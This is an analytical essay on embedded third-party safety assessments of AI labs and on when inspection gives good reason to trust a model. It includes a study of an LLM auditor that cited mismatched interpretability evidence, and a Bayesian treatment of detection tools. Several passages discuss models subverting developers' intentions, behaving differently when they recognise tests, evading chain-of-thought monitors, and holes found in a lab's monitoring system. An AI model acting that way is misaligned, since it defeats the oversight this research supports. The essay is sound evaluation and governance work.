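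Information that a company considers a crucial trade secret can also be evidence about a model's risks. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with past dealings between developers and evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. Redactions protect the company but leave readers unable to check the evaluators' conclusions.

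### The agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and the non-profit research lab Transluce.

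Transluce describes its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length. Some entries in the table for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI give only what OpenAI offers all its assessors.

| Assessor and host | What it may inspect | For how long | Whom it may interview | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
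| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams can, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | From October 2026 | Staff, who may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, intervention records, monitoring systems | Four months | Pre-approved staff. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else | Two reports, with confidential information redacted |
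| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A first phase covering that run | Relevant researchers and engineers, as the agreed scope requires | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Pre-approved researchers | A report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
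| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, during training runs | An ongoing collaboration | Relevant researchers and engineers, as the agreed scope requires | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest of the five. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). Anthropic compares this to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR.

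Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. CNA reports that Anthropic would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after that review. A middle tier will let evaluators publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge.

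The ban on architecture details makes white-box tests harder to verify. METR might be able to run a probe with Anthropic's internal tools without knowing how the network's parts connect, but it would struggle to check that the tools measure what Anthropic's researchers think they measure.

Apollo's rules on interviews at OpenAI could affect what readers learn. If an engineer tells Apollo in an interview that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also request redactions of evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

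Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of compute. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, the committee will learn of it, but Transluce can't tell the public.

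### Comparing the agreements with the promise

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that METR called in October for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

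Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, who calls Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. Korbak has an obvious grievance, but he also knows the subject well because he was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

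OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI is giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

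This is a reasonable defence of starting small, and OpenAI and Transluce already plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. But the defence doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise, because an employee studying alignment at OpenAI could presumably message a colleague without checking whether that colleague was on a list.

### Which questions need a model's internals

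Much of what these assessors want to know lies outside the model's weights. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that a model's risks depend partly on how its developer uses and governs it internally. They recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly, of how the developer monitors its own agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned. Evidence on the first two is mostly in code, logs and staff decisions. METR and Redwood used access to code and documents to find the holes in OpenAI's monitoring system. Studying the model's activations would not have shown them how the monitoring software worked.

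The four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI call for different evidence:

1. *Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.* Apollo needs the training data and a record of what earned a reward.
2. *Strong tests do not elicit subversion.* Apollo has to question the models, and fine-tuning or steering would make the tests harder to pass.
3. *Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.* The evidence is in OpenAI's logs, provided that its systems recorded the relevant actions.
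4. *Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion.* The chain of thought is enough if a model writes down its reasoning. If it doesn't, Apollo would need activations and a reliable way to read them.

Apollo could therefore investigate the first and third claims thoroughly without access to the model's activations. The access it called for in May would help with the second and fourth. OpenAI's list for the first stage includes models, checkpoints and "tools and compute" for independent testing, but it doesn't specifically mention activations, fine-tuning or steering.

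Goodfire is the only one of OpenAI's four assessors explicitly assigned to analyse model internals. Its work is also the least like an outside audit, since its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor training runs, fix faults and improve alignment. thezvi compares it to contract work. OpenAI's researchers may well learn a lot from Goodfire, but the public will have to wait for what Goodfire publishes.

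## When inspection gives good reason for trust

An outside assessor's report can make the public trust a model without giving anyone a good reason to. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill separates trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or institution they rely on. She complains that public debate concentrates on trust, which pollsters can measure easily. Trustworthiness is much harder to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. An audit is useful when it reveals how trustworthy something is, and O'Neill thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

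*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction for AI models. It calls a model trustworthy with respect to a particular "contract", such as diagnosing correctly or not discriminating by race, if the model can keep to that contract. A person trusts the model if she believes it will keep to the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. Her trust is *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

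Under this definition, one can test whether a user's trust is warranted by secretly making the model worse and seeing whether the trust falls. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional. If someone damaged the model behind the screens, she would trust the tool just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if the tool is excellent.

Warranted trust in a model can come from its behaviour or its reasoning. Trust based on reasoning requires a person to understand how the model really decides and to know what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A patient could follow every branch of a small decision tree for choosing chemotherapy drugs without knowing whether the branches were right.

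Inspecting a model makes it more trustworthy only if someone fixes the problems found, or if developers take more care because they expect inspection. But inspection can directly show people when to trust a model and when not to. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, but more often for some groups than for others. If it is correct for 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of an equal number of self-employed ones, a loan officer who learns this can rely on it for salaried applicants. She could also have learned this without looking inside the model, by splitting the test results by type of employment, but she would have had to think of that split.

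### The case for relying on a track record

People often trust things that nobody fully understands. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of paracetamol, which doctors have recommended for decades although researchers are still working out how it relieves pain. Patients trust it because of clinical trials and because they believe the regulators who approved it care about their safety. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model they can't explain if it is reliable and if its effects on people are ethically justified.

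Medicine also shows the danger of relying on explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. This was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false. A patient who insisted on understanding her treatment would have received a clear but mistaken explanation for an operation that was more destructive than necessary.

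Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that people can be justified in relying on a computer's results without following how it produced them. Their argument builds on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she knows nothing about retinas. On their view, people should likewise trust a computer simulation when it is a reliable process. Durán has since extended the argument from simulations to algorithms in general. Maya Krishnan reached a compatible conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020), that people can often achieve what they want from interpretability by other means.

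Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding isn't *sufficient* for trust. They imagine a simple, published formula that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it reduces the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the formula would stop trusting it. The example supports their point, but it also shows why inspection is useful, because the distrust is warranted. Someone who checked only a year of allocations could easily miss the rule, since few patients on the waiting list would drive such a car.

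A high success rate can also hide rare but serious errors, an objection the philosopher Paul Humphreys has raised against reliabilism. A face-matching program might identify the right suspect in nearly every case and still cause one innocent person to be imprisoned. That mistake would barely lower the program's overall accuracy, but a court might reasonably stop relying on it.

### When past performance stops being a guide

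Jacovi and colleagues point out that trust based on a model's behaviour is really trust in the evaluation. The test cases have to resemble the cases the model will meet later, and the score has to measure what the user cares about. If either condition fails, a long record of success can give very little reason to trust the model.

In a well-known example, Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network trained on hospital data about pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was accurate, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home, without the treatment that had made the predictions accurate.

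Defenders of track records can rightly reply that the hospital should have tested the network at the job it was going to do, and a careful trial would probably have exposed the problem. But the trial would have put people at risk, whereas someone who noticed the odd role of asthma could have raised the question before any patient was involved. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly argues that the problem with opaque medical models is that they may undermine efforts to make sure a model works beyond the data used to build it and to help clinicians and machines decide well together.

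The comparison with medicines fails more seriously when a model can recognise a test, because the model may then behave differently, while a paracetamol tablet acts the same way in a clinical trial as at home. A record from ordinary use is better evidence than one from tests, but it covers only the opportunities to misbehave that have come up so far. For example, a dishonest bookkeeper who is waiting for a large enough sum to steal will have an excellent record until it arrives.

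Developers also replace their models often. A new version with the same name may have learned different things, so the old version's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. A drug's fifty-year record doesn't have this problem if the formula has stayed the same.

These are good reasons to want more than a track record, but inspection tools need a track record too. Nobody can tell whether a probe detects deception just by looking at it. An assessor has to test it on models she already knows to be deceptive or honest and count how often it is right.

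### Whether people hold machines to a higher standard

Human decision-makers are opaque too, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the ones that led to their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people may be applying a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from people, because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli also defends explanations of neural networks that people can understand but that omit much of the computation.

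Courts already work without full transparency. According to Babic and colleagues, an American appeals judge reviews a trial judge's decision by asking whether the reasons he gave are sound and whether he made legal errors, without trying to discover what truly motivated him.

But people have other grounds for trusting a judge. They know a good deal about human motives from being human, and they can question a person over many years. Someone who abuses a position of trust may lose her career or go to prison. A model's users have had much less time to learn how such systems fail, and they can't count on the threat of prison to deter a model. One flaw in a widely used model can also affect every hospital that runs it, whereas a doctor with poor judgement harms her own patients.

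The charge of a double standard applies most strongly to the claim that nobody should ever trust a model without inspecting it, and much less to the claim that inspection helps. Employers don't read an accountant's brain because they can't, and because she has a right to privacy. But a developer already has its model's weights and activations on its own computers. If reading them reliably revealed hidden faults, being unable to do the same with accountants would be a poor reason not to read them.

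### What people do with a visible model

Even a completely readable model may not help its users judge when to rely on it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this with a simple model that estimated apartment prices. They varied how many facts about each apartment the model used and whether participants could see how it weighed those facts. They measured whether participants could predict the model's output, how far they departed from its advice, and whether they noticed its errors.

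People were better at predicting a model's output when they could see how it worked and it used only a few facts. But this did not make them better at catching the model's large mistakes, and sometimes made them worse, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This is sobering because the model was a short weighted sum and everything the participants saw was true, whereas an assessor reading a language model's activations has far more to look at, and some of it is wrong.

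Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from misplaced trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists who knew some of the mathematics behind the models developed unwarranted trust in them. They also cite Ghassemi and colleagues on a tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly improving their accuracy.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, more optimistically, that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' understanding of a model and make clinicians and AI more accurate together. This doesn't contradict the apartment study. An explanation could help a team do better on typical patients, and the team could still accept an occasional bad error from the model, which is usually the kind of error that matters to a safety assessor.

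### Evidence from the wrong case

The test for warranted trust also applies to evidence about internals. Researchers can replace the evidence with something irrelevant and see whether anyone relies on it less. Yoo (2026) did this in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, with the language model Qwen 2.5 7B as the auditor. The model had to write reports on 60 passages of AI policy, such as an exception in the EU AI Act, and cite evidence for its findings. It wrote ten versions of each report, with a different selection of evidence each time.

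In one version, the evidence was notes and key sentences from the passage. In another, it came from the internals of a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as that model processed the passage. This internal evidence included labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, readings from the logit lens and the effects of steering. A third version combined the notes with the internal evidence. For the control, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without telling it.

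Human reviewers scored these four versions from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except in the last column, which measures how far a report relied on misread or irrelevant internal evidence.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
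| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor was instructed to cite only evidence that directly supported a finding. It cited an average of 10.13 pieces of internal evidence per report when the evidence came from the right passage and 9.65 when it came from the wrong one. It cited the readable labels on autoencoder features especially often, using 93% of those available when they were relevant and 96% when they weren't.

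Yoo warns that 39 of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence were largely correct about the passage while misusing the internal evidence. Reviewers gave all 60 the worst possible score for misuse, and the 39 were those that scored 4 for correctness. They were mostly right because the auditor could still read the passage. Only three of the 39 included any caution about weak evidence. A supervisor who checked only the conclusions would have found little wrong with these reports and might have credited the internal evidence with conclusions it did not support.

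Yoo says the study did not test whether irrelevant internal evidence would fool human auditors. It also used only one, fairly small model as the auditor, and another model might have noticed the mismatch. The number of citations shows what the auditor mentioned but not what influenced its conclusions, although the fall in correctness suggests that the wrong evidence did some harm.

The results also provide little evidence about using internals to look for hidden behaviour. The auditor's job was to interpret a policy passage, and the text contained everything it needed, so another model's activations could add little. The auditor's reports were slightly more useful when it had both kinds of evidence, but that package contained about 23 items, compared with about three in the notes alone, so the gain may have come from having more material.

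The control would be just as useful in a safety audit. An organiser could give some assessors activation readings from the wrong model and ask how confident they were in their conclusions. If they were about as confident as the assessors who had the right readings, the readings would not have been the reason for their confidence.

### How much a result should change someone's mind

A person who relies on evidence properly should change her mind by an amount that depends on how often the evidence is wrong. Suppose that 2% of models of some kind have a particular hidden flaw. An inspection tool flags 90% of the models that have it, but also 5% of the models that don't. Among 1,000 models, the expected results are:

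| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Not flawed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 flagged models, 18 have the flaw, so a flag raises the probability from 2% to about 27%. In symbols:

$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.27.$$

Of the 933 models that pass, two have the flaw, so a clean result lowers the probability of a flaw to about 0.2%. A flagged model has about a one-in-four chance of having the flaw, so the flag is probably a false alarm, but a developer should still investigate before releasing the model because the flaw is serious. If a second tool with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises to about 87%, assuming the two tools' errors are independent. But two probes trained on the same examples of dishonesty might both react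 to the same harmless habit, in which case the second flag would add very little evidence.

The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who thinks that 10% of such models have the flaw should put the chance that this one does at about 67% after a flag and 1.2% after a clean result. That person and the one who started at 2% can both reason correctly from the same inspection and still disagree about whether to release the model.

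The 90% detection rate is the hardest number to obtain, because researchers can measure it only for flaws they planted themselves. If the tool catches only 30% of accidental flaws, a clean result leaves about a 1.5% chance of a flaw, seven times the figure from the first calculation. If it catches none, a clean result leaves the chance slightly above 2%, because false alarms have removed some sound models from the group that passes.

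Even the rate for planted flaws may be uncertain. If the 90% comes from a test in which the tool caught nine of ten flaws, the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. A clean result would then leave a probability of about 1% that a flaw is present.

The 5% false-alarm rate has the same problem. It has to be measured on models that researchers believe are sound, and some of those may have unnoticed flaws. If the true rate on a new kind of model were 30%, a flag would raise the probability only from 2% to about 6%.

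### What the public needs to know about assessors

Most people can't do these calculations for the models they use, because they don't have access to the models or any way to judge the tools. They have to rely on someone else's assessment. Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's opinion as one legitimate source of trust in a model, but note that deciding whether an expert is trustworthy is a matter of trust between people. The expert may also have less at stake than the people who rely on her. For example, an assessor who wrongly approves a medical model may never be treated using it.

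Publishing more information doesn't necessarily solve this. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argues that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. It can also produce so much information that it confuses people, unless someone they already trust sorts it. An 800-page safety report full of activation plots would be transparent, but most readers couldn't use it.

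Simplifying information can hide important differences. In her lecture on auditing, O'Neill points to school league tables, which parents can easily understand but which treat exam marks in every subject as equivalent. A single safety score for an AI model would have the same weakness. It might combine a thorough test for biological weapons knowledge with a poor test for deception, and a reader couldn't tell which test accounted for a good score.

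O'Neill says that people who place trust well usually have some evidence of the other party's honesty, competence, reliability and motives. A non-expert could check much of this about an AI assessor without understanding neural networks. She would need to know exactly what the assessor claims, whether the assessor tested the version of the model that the public uses, and what access the developer refused. She would also need to know who chose and paid the assessor and who could alter the report before publication. Agreements for embedded assessors already settle some of these points, though not always in the public's favour.

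Competence is harder for an outsider to judge, and an assessor's reputation is a weak substitute for results. The most useful evidence would be how often the assessor had been right when someone else already knew the answer. Laboratories that test blood or drinking water can be checked this way, using samples whose contents are known to whoever runs the check. A regulator could similarly send an assessor a mixture of sound models and models with known flaws, without saying which were which, and publish her hits, misses and false alarms.

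The same regulator could keep a record of each assessor's verdicts and compare them with faults discovered later. This would slowly provide some evidence of how well assessors detect accidental flaws, which tests with planted flaws can't provide. The record would still be incomplete, because it would include only the faults that somebody eventually found. The public would also have to trust the regulator, but they wouldn't need to know what a probe is to understand that an assessor had missed four out of ten flawed models.
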